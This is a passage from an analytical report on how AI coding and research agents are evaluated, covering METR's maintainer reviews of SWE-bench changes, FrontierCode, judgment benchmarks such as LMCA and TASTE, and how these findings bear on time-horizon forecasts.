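Better instructions might prevent some of the failures. METR notes that an agent could easily respond to a reminder such as "you forgot to add documentation", and that project-specific prompts with good examples might narrow the gap. But a mergeable change has to avoid all the failures at once. METR had spent a few hours improving the agent's instructions, including those on how to test its solutions, and 14 of the 15 runs still lacked adequate tests.

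How much the minor faults matter also depends on the project. Hundreds of people contribute to stdlib-js and hypothesis, so those projects need strict standards to stay manageable, but a small company's internal tool may not. METR considered whether documentation and tidy code will matter less once AI agents do most of the editing, since agents can type faster and hold more in memory than people. It thought this somewhat unlikely, because such standards become more useful as a project grows.

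### Maintainers review SWE-bench Verified

The reviewers in August 2025 worked for METR, not for the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026) describes a larger test with four active maintainers. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one on Sphinx (a program that generates documentation) and one on pytest (a testing tool). These three projects account for 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified.

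The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). The pull requests came from existing Epoch AI runs. The main analysis uses the 265 that passed the benchmark's tests and counts any pull request that failed them as rejected.

METR made the reviews as realistic as it could. The maintainers worked on GitHub, the website where these projects normally handle pull requests, and did not know whether a person or a model had written a change. They applied their usual standards, except that METR told them to ignore missing tests because nobody had asked the agents to write any. METR also removed stray debugging files from the changes, so neither those files nor missing tests can explain a rejection.

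METR mixed in 47 of the original human changes, which the projects had merged years before, to find out how often the maintainers would reject good work. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model whose changes are accepted 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests (standard error 2.7). Without it, the difference was 34.9 points. Together these figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the problems and produced a change the maintainers would accept on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. That means the maintainers accepted about 39% of the test-passing AI changes, compared with 68% of the human ones. METR says roughly half of the test-passing changes would not be merged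 even after allowing for noise, though these averages imply a share closer to 40%.

### Disagreement among maintainers

If maintainers turn down a third of the changes their own projects once accepted, a rejection may reflect the reviewer as much as the code. Much of this disagreement seems to be about final details. The maintainers rated the average human change as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way there.

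METR repeated the analysis with a lower bar, counting a change as a success if it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The gap between the tests and the maintainers was still 23.8 points before any adjustment. This is good evidence that fussiness about details doesn't explain most of the gap.

The size of the adjustment is less certain because it rests on only 47 human changes. The true acceptance rate for human changes could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognized some human changes, since the code is already in their projects. If they accepted those more readily, the true gap is somewhat smaller than METR's figure.

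The tests could also have rejected changes that a maintainer would accept. METR had the maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and they found a valid change for only one problem. Correcting for this made little difference. However, METR had not picked the changes at random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. OpenAI's audit, published two weeks earlier, had found that at least 16% of the benchmark's problems were faulty. At a rate of 19%, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 12.

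### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers chose a main reason for each rejected change. Some changes did not resolve the issue or had bugs, and others resolved it but broke other code. The mildest category was code quality, which covers wordy code and departures from the project's standards.

The mix of problems the maintainers found changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes had faults in the core function. With Claude Opus 4, many changes that would have failed the tests with earlier models had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

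The gap has two parts. Some rejected changes passed the tests even though the code did not work, and more thorough tests would catch these false passes. Other changes worked, but the maintainers rejected them for reasons that ordinary tests do not check.

### The same results as time horizons

METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons. SWE-bench Verified gives the human time for each problem as a range, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and METR used the geometric mean of the two ends, in this case 30 minutes.

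| Model | 50% horizon, scored by tests | 50% horizon, scored by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

METR describes the difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as roughly sevenfold and considers the large drop in level its most robust finding about horizons. The exact factor is not robust, ranging from two to about 20 in the table. It also depends on extending the fitted curves beyond the data to find the 50% point, because the benchmark's problems vary little in length. METR appears to have fitted the curves to the maintainers' unadjusted decisions. If so, part of the drop reflects the maintainers' tendency to reject even good human changes.

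These horizons also can't be compared directly with those from METR's own suite, where GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. SWE-bench Verified's time estimates don't assume a newcomer is doing the work, so the same work counts as a shorter task there than in METR's suite.

### Whether the gap was widening

The models improved more slowly when measured by maintainers' decisions than by test scores, with a difference of 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5), which METR calls only suggestive. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). Maintainers' scores rose more slowly than test scores in Sphinx and pytest but seemed to rise faster in scikit-learn. For time horizons, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in doubling time ran from −158 months to 2 months, which METR considers too wide to take seriously.

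Even if the 9.6 points are real, they do not show that newer models' changes were less likely to be mergeable. The share of problems on which a model passed the tests rose from about 32% to about 66% in 15 months, or about 27 points a year. If the maintainers had rejected a constant 42% of passing changes, after adjustment, the gap would still have grown by about 11 points a year, close to METR's result, because there were more passing changes to reject.

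### No chance to revise

The agents had one attempt and no reviewer comments, whereas the human changes had gone through review and revision before the projects merged them. METR's comparison of AI models with people is therefore not on equal terms, and METR does not claim that the models could not write mergeable code. It thinks better prompts could resolve many of the remaining problems. It also suggests measuring how long agents and people take to reach a finished change when they get feedback along the way.

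This objection matters most when the question is how useful an agent is to a team. If the agent can fix most rejected changes after a short comment, each rejection takes only a few minutes of a maintainer's time, and the tests may give a fair picture of the agent's usefulness. The objection matters less for a time horizon, which describes what an agent does unaided. Although the comparison with human authors is unfair, the tests and the maintainers scored the same first attempts, so the difference between their scores is a fair measure of what the tests miss.

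The reviews were also less realistic because maintainers lacked the automatic checks that normally run on every pull request, which METR could not provide for old versions of the code. The changes were small too, with the original human solutions averaging about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in the August 2025 test. In both of METR's tests, many test-passing changes were not mergeable, but the two rates are not comparable.

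### A benchmark built on maintainers' criteria

The models in these three tests are all out of date. Current models are tested in FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, released in June with 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. They spent much of that time deciding and writing down in advance what would make a solution mergeable.

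No maintainer reads the agents' solutions. Programs and a language model apply the written criteria:

| What the criterion concerns | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|
| The change does what the task asks | Runs hidden tests. On complex tasks, a language model first adapts the tests or the code so that a valid solution doesn't fail over a different function name |
| The project still works and follows its formatting rules | Runs the project's own build and style commands |
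| The agent's tests are meaningful | Runs them on the old code, where they have to fail |
| The change touches only what it needs to | Limits the files and the number of lines, sometimes with a language model's judgment |
| The code is readable and fits the project | A language model compares the change with a written description |

Maintainers mark some criteria as blockers, meaning they would refuse to merge a change that fails one. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria it meets.

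One task shows how working code can fail a blocker. The agent has to create a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning a program prints. When a warning was several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and printed the others directly. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed LOG_WARNING to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution scored zero.

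A human reviewer would probably have asked for a small correction and then merged the change. But FrontierCode, like METR's tests, gives the agent no second attempt. It partly addresses the objection that agents merely lack instructions, because each prompt includes the project's guidelines on tests, formatting and style. In this task, the guidelines covered which commands to run and how to register new tests. Cognition leaves out some details that a careful programmer could infer, because it wants to measure whether agents infer them.

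Before Cognition accepts a task, the task's author must test the grading by writing a deliberately lazy or wrong solution, which should fail, and a valid but unusual one, which should pass. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to check that their scores come out in the right order. Lu and colleagues report a false positive rate 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI later found to have many broken tasks.

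### Scores on FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, keeps most of this method and raises the standard. It draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers. Compared with version 1.1, its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that an agent should work out from the instructions and the code. For example, if a task describes a bug that also exists in a related place, a thorough agent fixes it in both places.

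Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and xAI's Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Claude Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% means that it must have met the maintainers' minimum requirements for merging in at least 49.1% of its attempts. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and no solution can score more than 100%, so the share that cleared the blockers can't be lower than the score. It can be higher, because a solution that clears every blocker can still lose points. For example, an agent that clears every blocker on 60% of tasks, and earns 80% of the available weight on those, scores 48%. Claude Fable 5.2's result is far better than what METR's reviewers saw from the models of 2025, even though Cognition's tasks are probably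 much harder than the typical SWE-bench Verified problem.

On the 50 hardest tasks of the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 led in June with 13.4%. Claude Fable 5 then scored 29.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Since 2025, developers have found ways to improve agents' performance on criteria that go well beyond ordinary tests.

Some models' scores fell much more than others' on version 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped nine points from its 54.6% on version 1.1, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 dropped from 44.2% to 17.7%. Version 2.0 has both larger tasks and stricter criteria, so the scores don't show how much each change contributed to the drops.

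FrontierCode cannot replace METR's comparison because it gives a zero both to a solution that doesn't work and to one that works but ignores the project's conventions. The score alone does not show how many of the current models' failed solutions would have passed ordinary tests, so it cannot show whether the gap METR measured has narrowed.

The benchmark also has no counterpart to METR's 47 human changes, and its standard may well be higher than the one people meet in practice. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition reports that its audits often found subtle faults in the merged versions. Some of the original human changes would presumably fail the criteria too, so a score below 50% does not show that an agent is worse than the typical human contributor.

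Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it trains its own coding models and ranks them on the benchmark. The benchmark's tasks are private, so outsiders cannot check the criteria. Cognition built one of these models, SWE-2, by giving Kimi K3 further reinforcement learning (*Introducing SWE-2*, 2026). In Cognition's later comparison of eight models on both versions of the benchmark, SWE-2 came third on version 1.1 with 50.0% and sixth on version 2.0 with 23.9%. Cognition would probably not have published that drop if it wanted to flatter its own model.

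FrontierCode would meet METR's definition of automatic scoring, since software determines every score once the maintainers have written the criteria. Automatically scored tasks can therefore measure mergeability, but they take a long time to build. At 40 hours each, the first 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours, more than twice the time that people spent on all the timed attempts behind TH1.

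## Agents on work that needs judgment to score

FrontierCode works because maintainers can write down in advance what makes a code change acceptable. Nobody has a comparable checklist for a promising research idea or a good philosophical argument. The November report by Kinniment and colleagues describes METR's tests of models on this kind of work.

### AI-designed evaluations

METR seems to have kept automatic scoring for the time-horizon trend but relaxed it for a few separate tests of judgment in AI research. When models designed evaluations, METR scored them holistically, meaning that a person judged whether the whole result was good enough to use. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Faisal reports the same result, but also quotes METR as placing Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been "clearly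 below the bar".

Both statements can be true if a design can meet the bar without being good enough to use. It might be sound enough to discuss but not worth the weeks it would take to build. On that reading, the best model went from clearly inadequate to marginal in a year, and METR still has no AI-designed evaluation that it wants to run.

The evaluation-design result does not show how far the models are behind people. METR's staff know what METR needs, but they might also turn down most evaluations that outside researchers proposed. Measuring the gap would require a comparison with human work, like the one in METR's SWE-bench Verified study.

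In June, METR gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task, and the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. In its November evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called that model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR based this mainly on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It still thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

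### Rating philosophical arguments

In METR's other test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The test was probably LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), which METR (2026) had used in September as one of five tasks to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset built to test reasoning about questions that have no accessible right answer and no agreed method for finding one, such as whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory. People who disagree about the answer can often still agree on whether a particular objection is any good, so the dataset pairs short texts that defend a position with critiques of them. Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1, first on how central the attacked point is, how strongly the critique attacks it, whether its claims are correct and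 how clear it is, among other things, and then overall.

In one text, a moral conclusion is supposed to follow from two factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This fails because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. A better critique is that the second premise implies a moral claim, namely that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

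In 2025 experiments by Cooper and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness. They describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without much thought. More generally capable models tended to do better, but letting a model reason at length usually did not help.

According to Epoch AI, the dataset currently contains 560 texts, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 expert ratings. A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The creators estimate that the best achievable score is about 85, because the experts do not fully agree. Four to six people independently rated about 50 of the critiques to measure this disagreement.

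A program can calculate this score, so LMCA meets METR's definition of automatic scoring even though it tests philosophical judgment. Experts made the 2,140 ratings in advance. At 5 to 15 minutes for a short item, the ratings would take roughly 180 to 535 hours, but testing another model takes none of the experts' time. When the task is to design an evaluation, someone has to read every new design. Automatic scoring is therefore much easier to use when an agent judges other people's work than when it produces work that needs judging.

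LMCA has weaknesses that could raise or lower models' scores. In the 2025 version, critiques written by models were disproportionately weak and long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong, so a model could score well by recognizing the style. But the researchers also deliberately added critiques on which their best model judges disagreed, which makes the dataset harder for models than an ordinary sample of arguments. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques and the next most active rater only 211, so agreement with the experts was largely agreement with Cooper.

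### Choosing research ideas

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Wang (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two other new models scored near chance.

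A model that guesses on all 92 pairs will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases. The best result in August was at the edge of that range, and testing several models makes a lucky score more likely. If ten models guessed independently, at least one would get 55 or more pairs right about a third of the time. The small differences between models on TASTE therefore mean little. The gap between the models and the human estimate of 77% is much too large to be chance, although it depends on how good that estimate is.

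Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, point out that TASTE scores models against experts' preferences and not against how the research turned out. The experts could be wrong about which proposal is better. Jaffe and Sherburn's own benchmark uses results instead. It has eight machine learning problems, and one attempt goes as follows:

1. The model under test reads the problem and describes an experiment. It cannot write or run the code for it.
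2. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment on a single H100 (a powerful AI chip) and reports the results.
3. The model interprets the results and designs the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours of computing time or 120 hours have passed.
4. A program scores the final solution on data that the model has not seen.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to attempt the same problems with the same coding agent, with at least two experts on each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the baseline. They measure a model's skill by comparing the computing time it and the expert need to reach the same score. If the expert needed 20 hours and the model needs 10, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per attempt.

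The model that METR rated borderline at designing evaluations beat experts at designing experiments. The difference is probably due to feedback. On TasteVal, someone else has already chosen the problem, and the model gets a score after each experiment, so it can correct course. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made the problems easy to verify. A model halfway through designing an evaluation gets no comparable feedback on whether METR will want to use it.

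On TasteVal, newer models reach a good solution much sooner, but the quality of their solutions is improving more slowly. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of computing time, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests the earlier step of deciding what to work on. Six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals in four fields, based on the literature up to 2025. The benchmark scores the proposals by how closely they match what researchers in those fields published in 2026. The models chose similar tasks and general methods but rarely the same concrete approaches.

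Matching other researchers is a questionable goal, since a brilliant idea that nobody else had would count against the model. The study also had experts review proposals and papers without knowing which came from AI. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. The AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, so those ideas were probably weaker, rather than good ones that researchers had missed. The comparison still somewhat favors people, because researchers tend to publish the ideas that worked and abandon many of the others.

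### Research tasks inside OpenAI

These tests use tasks that evaluators made up or selected. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) instead covers work that the company's researchers gave to their agents. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models for users. A program can test much of this software for speed and correct output, so a lack of automatic checks is unlikely to explain the failures. Real tasks must also be difficult for other reasons, such as the size of the codebase or what the agent needs to know about it.

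Faisal reports that OpenAI acknowledged that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on the easier, verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. But the 46% figure is weak evidence about open-ended research. In its September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue, so they had made many of the judgments before an agent received its task.

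The researchers also chose which tasks to delegate. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the agents' progress if the researchers delegated harder tasks as the models improved, and overstates it if they learned which tasks the agents did well and delegated more of those. Testing every model on the same fixed set of tasks avoids both problems.

### Ways to score without a program

When experts rate several qualities of the same work, they may divide their criticism among those qualities differently. Two experts gave one LMCA critique about voting systems the same overall rating of 0.35, but one rated its centrality 0.5 and its strength 0.67, while the other rated them 0.34 and 0.94. Although the separate ratings differ clearly, the products of centrality and strength are almost equal, at 0.34 and 0.32. Cooper and colleagues therefore use only the product when they score models.

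When experts disagreed strongly, they discussed the item and could add a revised rating. This catches oversights but takes more expert time per item. Cooper also reviewed the items where the human ratings differed most from those of the strongest model judges. That may have corrected some human errors, but it could also bring the human ratings closer to those of the model judges, which the human ratings are supposed to test.

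Another method is to compare an agent's work with a professional's. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI showed experts a model's and a professional's work on the same assignment, such as a report, without saying which was which. The experts chose the better one or called it a tie. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of these comparisons. Several generations of models have come out since.

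Each comparison took the experts more than an hour on average, and every new model requires new comparisons. Experts may also guess which piece came from a model. The LMCA raters were not told who had written each critique, but Cooper and colleagues say it was often obvious when a language model had. Experts may then mark a piece down because they dislike the typical style of AI writing, or mark it up because its polish impresses them. A comparison also shows only which piece is better, so an agent can win with unusable work if the professional's is worse.

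An evaluator can avoid this by asking whether a client would accept the work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 freelance projects that took professionals about 29 hours on average. Reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's result as at least as good as the professional's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. That result is over a year old and is weak evidence about current agents, but it shows how strict the standard is.

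Acceptance is a clear yes or no, so the results are easy to interpret, but they don't show how close a failed project came to being acceptable. A project with one missing file fails just as an empty folder does, even if the client could get the file with a single message. Reviewing also takes a lot of work, because each reviewer has to examine a large and varied set of files. And because the reviewers didn't order the work themselves, they have to guess what the clients would have tolerated.

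Language models cost far less than human judges, but they make errors of their own. When *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested 14 models on 502 choices between two options in research and engineering, swapping the order of the options changed many models' answers. The benchmark therefore asks each question in both orders and counts it as correct only if the model is right both times. Under this rule, a judge that always picks the first option scores 0%, rather than the 50% it would get if each question were asked once in random order. A judge that guesses at random each time scores 25%.

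Random errors also make a large difference in quality look small. Suppose one agent's work is better than another's on 80% of tasks. A judge that picks the better piece 60% of the time, like the best model on TASTE, would prefer the first agent on 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56%, of tasks. Human judges, who are right an estimated 77% of the time, would prefer it on 66%. More comparisons would estimate the 56% more precisely but would not bring it closer to 80%.

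If models are worse than experts at rating arguments and research proposals, replacing the experts with models is riskiest for the tasks that lack a scoring program. Models may be more useful for narrower questions. In TasteVal, an auditor based on Claude Opus 5.5 looks for submissions that broke the rules, and Jaffe and Sherburn check every flagged case by hand. The manual check removes false alarms but doesn't catch violations that the auditor missed. The auditor also uses the same model as the benchmark's top performer, so the two may have the same blind spots.

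### What a time horizon would need

Estimating a time horizon requires many tasks of different lengths. In its March analysis, METR found that even with about 230 tasks, the choice of tasks alone often made the estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. METR has only a few judgment tasks. LMCA has more than a thousand items, but the short ones take an expert 5 to 15 minutes each, so even a perfect score on those would not show whether a model can handle a judgment problem that takes a week.

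Each task also needs a human time, and most of those in TH2 are already estimates. METR found that about 80% of its estimates on the earlier suite were within a factor of four of the true length. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times on that suite, the confidence intervals for horizons widened by 14%. The effect is probably larger when most of the times are estimates.

Work that needs judgment is especially hard to time. One researcher may think of a useful evaluation in an afternoon, while another may work for a month without finding one. If METR averaged only the successful attempts, as it does for its other tasks, devising an evaluation would look like a short task even though most people fail at it. Human completion times also don't count the years of training that let a philosopher assess an argument in ten minutes. A model could fail at such ten-minute tasks and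 still complete software projects that take people a week.

Finally, METR's formula needs a success threshold for every task, but LMCA produces a correlation rather than a pass or fail. An evaluator could count a rating as correct if it is within 0.2 of the experts' average, but a limit of 0.3 would give every model a longer horizon, and neither limit is obviously better. With blind comparisons, an agent could pass by winning or tying. If ties are rare, two equally good professionals would each pass about half the time, so a 50% success rate would mean that the agent matches a professional at that task length, whereas on an HCAST task it means that the agent reaches a fixed target in half its runs.

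The Remote Labor Index comes closest to supporting a time-horizon estimate, because its projects have human times and reviewers either accept or reject the work. But the success rate is 2.5%, so any 50% horizon would depend on extending the curve to tasks far shorter than most of the projects. METR's evaluation-design test also sets a standard for passing, but it covers only one kind of task. Its rating rose from "clearly below" to "borderline above" within a year, which shows improvement, but two verbal ratings are not enough to calculate a doubling time. Faisal reports that METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

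## Whether scorable tasks overstate ability in general

Nobody has measured a time horizon for work that needs judgment, so the claim that METR's horizons overstate agents' general ability rests on an argument. It has three premises:

1. The suites behind the published horizons consist almost entirely of tasks that a program can score.
2. Agents succeed less often on other work that takes people just as long.
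3. Much of the work people do is of that other kind.

If all three hold, an agent's horizon on work in general is shorter than its published horizon.

METR built the suites this way on purpose, and it agrees with premise 3. It writes on its time horizons page that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, partly because most jobs do not consist of "well-specified, algorithmic tasks". The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 2. The evidence for that premise includes maintainers' rejections of code that passed its tests and agents' lower success rates on messier tasks, but nearly all of it comes from software.

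This conclusion is about the level of the horizon. Some critics also claim that the published horizon grows too fast, which requires the stronger premise that agents' disadvantage on other work increases as they improve. If an agent's horizon on work in general is always a tenth of its published horizon, the published level is ten times too high but the doubling time is right.

"Work in general" is also a vague standard. Nguyen and Fithian define a horizon relative to a distribution of tasks, as the time a task takes humans when an agent's average success rate on those tasks falls to a given level. To apply this to work in general, someone would have to decide whether to weight tasks by hours worked, pay or something else, and that decision could change the horizon a great deal.

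The definition also assumes that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, which may not always be true. In his January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa mentions SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should be a decent proxy for the hours involved. Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why. If success doesn't depend on length for some kind of work, that work has no time horizon, so scorable tasks can't overstate it.

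### How much unacceptable work shortens the horizon

A simple calculation shows how large the error in the level could be. Suppose a careful reviewer would accept a share q of the runs that pass automatic scoring, and that q is the same at every task length. Suppose also that the reviewer would accept none of the runs that fail. With natural logarithms, METR's curve for the probability of passing a task of length t is

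p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the published 50% horizon. The probability of acceptable work is q × p(t). The new 50% horizon, h*, is the length at which this product equals one half:

q/(1 + (h*/h)^β) = 0.5

(h*/h)^β = 2q − 1 = (q − 0.5)/0.5

h/h* = exp(ln(0.5/(q − 0.5))/β)

The last line gives the factor by which the horizon shrinks. The slope β follows from the distance between the 50% and 80% horizons. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter, then 4^(1/β) = 5 and β is about 0.86. Five is the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues found. GPT-5's two horizons, which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives as two hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, are about 5.5 times apart. The table shows the factor for the whole range:

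| Share of passing runs that are acceptable (q) | 80% horizon 4 times shorter (β = 1) | 5 times shorter (β ≈ 0.86) | 6 times shorter (β ≈ 0.77) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.25 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 75% | 2 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 60% | 5 | 6.5 | 8 |
| 55% | 10 | 14.5 | 20 |
| 50% | no 50% horizon | no 50% horizon | no 50% horizon |

At q = 50%, an agent would have to pass every run for half of its work to be acceptable, and the curve reaches a 100% pass rate only at a task length of zero. Near that point, small differences in q have a large effect. Lowering q from 60% to 55% more than doubles the factor by which the horizon shrinks, whereas lowering it from 90% to 75% multiplies that factor by only 1.7. After METR's adjustment for noise, maintainers accepted about 58% of the AI changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, which would make the horizon about eight times shorter. But an error of a few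 points in that percentage could change the factor to five or 15.

An agent has an 80% horizon only if reviewers accept more than 80% of its passing runs. If they accept 75% (q = 0.75), the agent has no 80% horizon, and its 50% horizon shrinks by a little over half.

These numbers are only an illustration, and the assumption of a constant q is doubtful. Longer projects can go wrong in more ways that the tests don't cover, so q may fall with length. If it does, the error affects the horizon's growth rate as well as its level. Suppose reviewers accept 90% of passing runs on one-hour tasks, 80% on eight-hour tasks and 70% on 64-hour tasks. As the horizon for acceptable work rises from one hour to 64, the published horizon rises from 1.3 hours to about 185. That is 7.2 doublings instead of six, so a published doubling time of 3.6 months would correspond to a true doubling time of 4.3 months.

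Newer agents may also produce acceptable work more often at every task length. If q rose from 0.6 to 0.75, the factor would fall from 6.5 to 2.2, and the horizon for acceptable work would grow by about one and a half doublings more than the published horizon.

The calculation also leaves the human times unchanged, which understates an agent's horizon for acceptable work. A baseliner who had to satisfy a maintainer would need extra time to write documentation and tests. If this made every task take people 1.5 times as long, that horizon would be 1.5 times as long too, and the factor at q = 0.6 would be about 4.3 instead of 6.5.

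### Delays from a lower level and from slower growth

If a time horizon is too high by a constant factor k, it reaches any milestone log₂(k) doublings too early, whether that milestone is a working month or a working year. For k = 6.5, this is 2.7 doublings, or about ten months at 3.6 months per doubling.

If the doubling time is wrong instead, the delay gets longer with every doubling. The table starts from a published horizon of 40 hours, in line with the rough figure for November 2026, and shows how many months it takes to reach three milestones:

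| Milestone | Published trend (doubling every 3.6 months) | Horizon 6.5 times shorter, same growth | Same starting horizon, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 7 | 17 | 14 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 32 | 42 | 63 |

An error in the level of the time horizon matters more for forecasts of near milestones than for distant ones, where an error in the growth rate matters more. Forecasts of very capable AI are mostly about distant milestones. METR used this reasoning when it announced the original trend, writing that even if its measurements were off by a factor of ten, agents would still complete tasks that take humans days or weeks in under a decade. At seven months per doubling, a tenfold error shifts the forecast by 3.3 doublings, or just under two years.

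### Errors in the human times

Witkin rejects this defense and argues that the graph cannot support conclusions about level or growth. Much of his case concerns how long the tasks took humans, so it would apply equally to a hand-scored suite. For example, he points out that METR paid HCAST baseliners $50 to $100 an hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task. Most baseliners therefore earned more by working slowly, which would make tasks look too long and agents too capable.

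In an essay on the original paper, Epoch AI thinks the pay encouraged people to guess quickly or give up so they could move on to more lucrative tasks. Whether baseliners had more incentive to hurry or to drag out a task probably depended on how much other work they could get, since someone with another task waiting gains nothing by working slowly.

Witkin's argument about growth is more important. He says METR's errors are uneven, so they do not cancel out in the trend. Engineers with the right specialty might do the long tasks much faster than METR's baseliners did but save little time on the short ones. The true range of task lengths would then be narrower than it looks, and horizons would have grown more slowly.

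Baseliners' times could overstate the length of long tasks more than short ones, but task lengths span such a wide range that only a very large error would change the long-run trend much. Kwa puts the range at a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If specialists needed as long as the baseliners on the shortest tasks but only a fifth of the time on the longest, with a steady change in between, the range would shrink by 2.3 doublings and a seven-month doubling time would become 8.5 months. Even if specialists were 18 times faster on the longest tasks, the highest ratio METR found between contractors and maintainers, the doubling time would rise to only about ten months.

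The little evidence available suggests that the difference between contractors and maintainers isn't concentrated in long tasks. On METR's own code, contractors took about 14 to 18 times as long as maintainers on three five-minute issues but less than six times as long on a 20-minute one. This proves very little, because there were only four issues with one contractor each.

The recent trend is more vulnerable to this kind of error. Kwa, crediting his colleague Tom Cunningham, notes that most of the longer tasks have no human baselines. If METR systematically misjudged their length, it could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. Going from one hour to 12 hours takes only 3.6 doublings, and a fivefold error that built up over that range would account for almost two-thirds of them.

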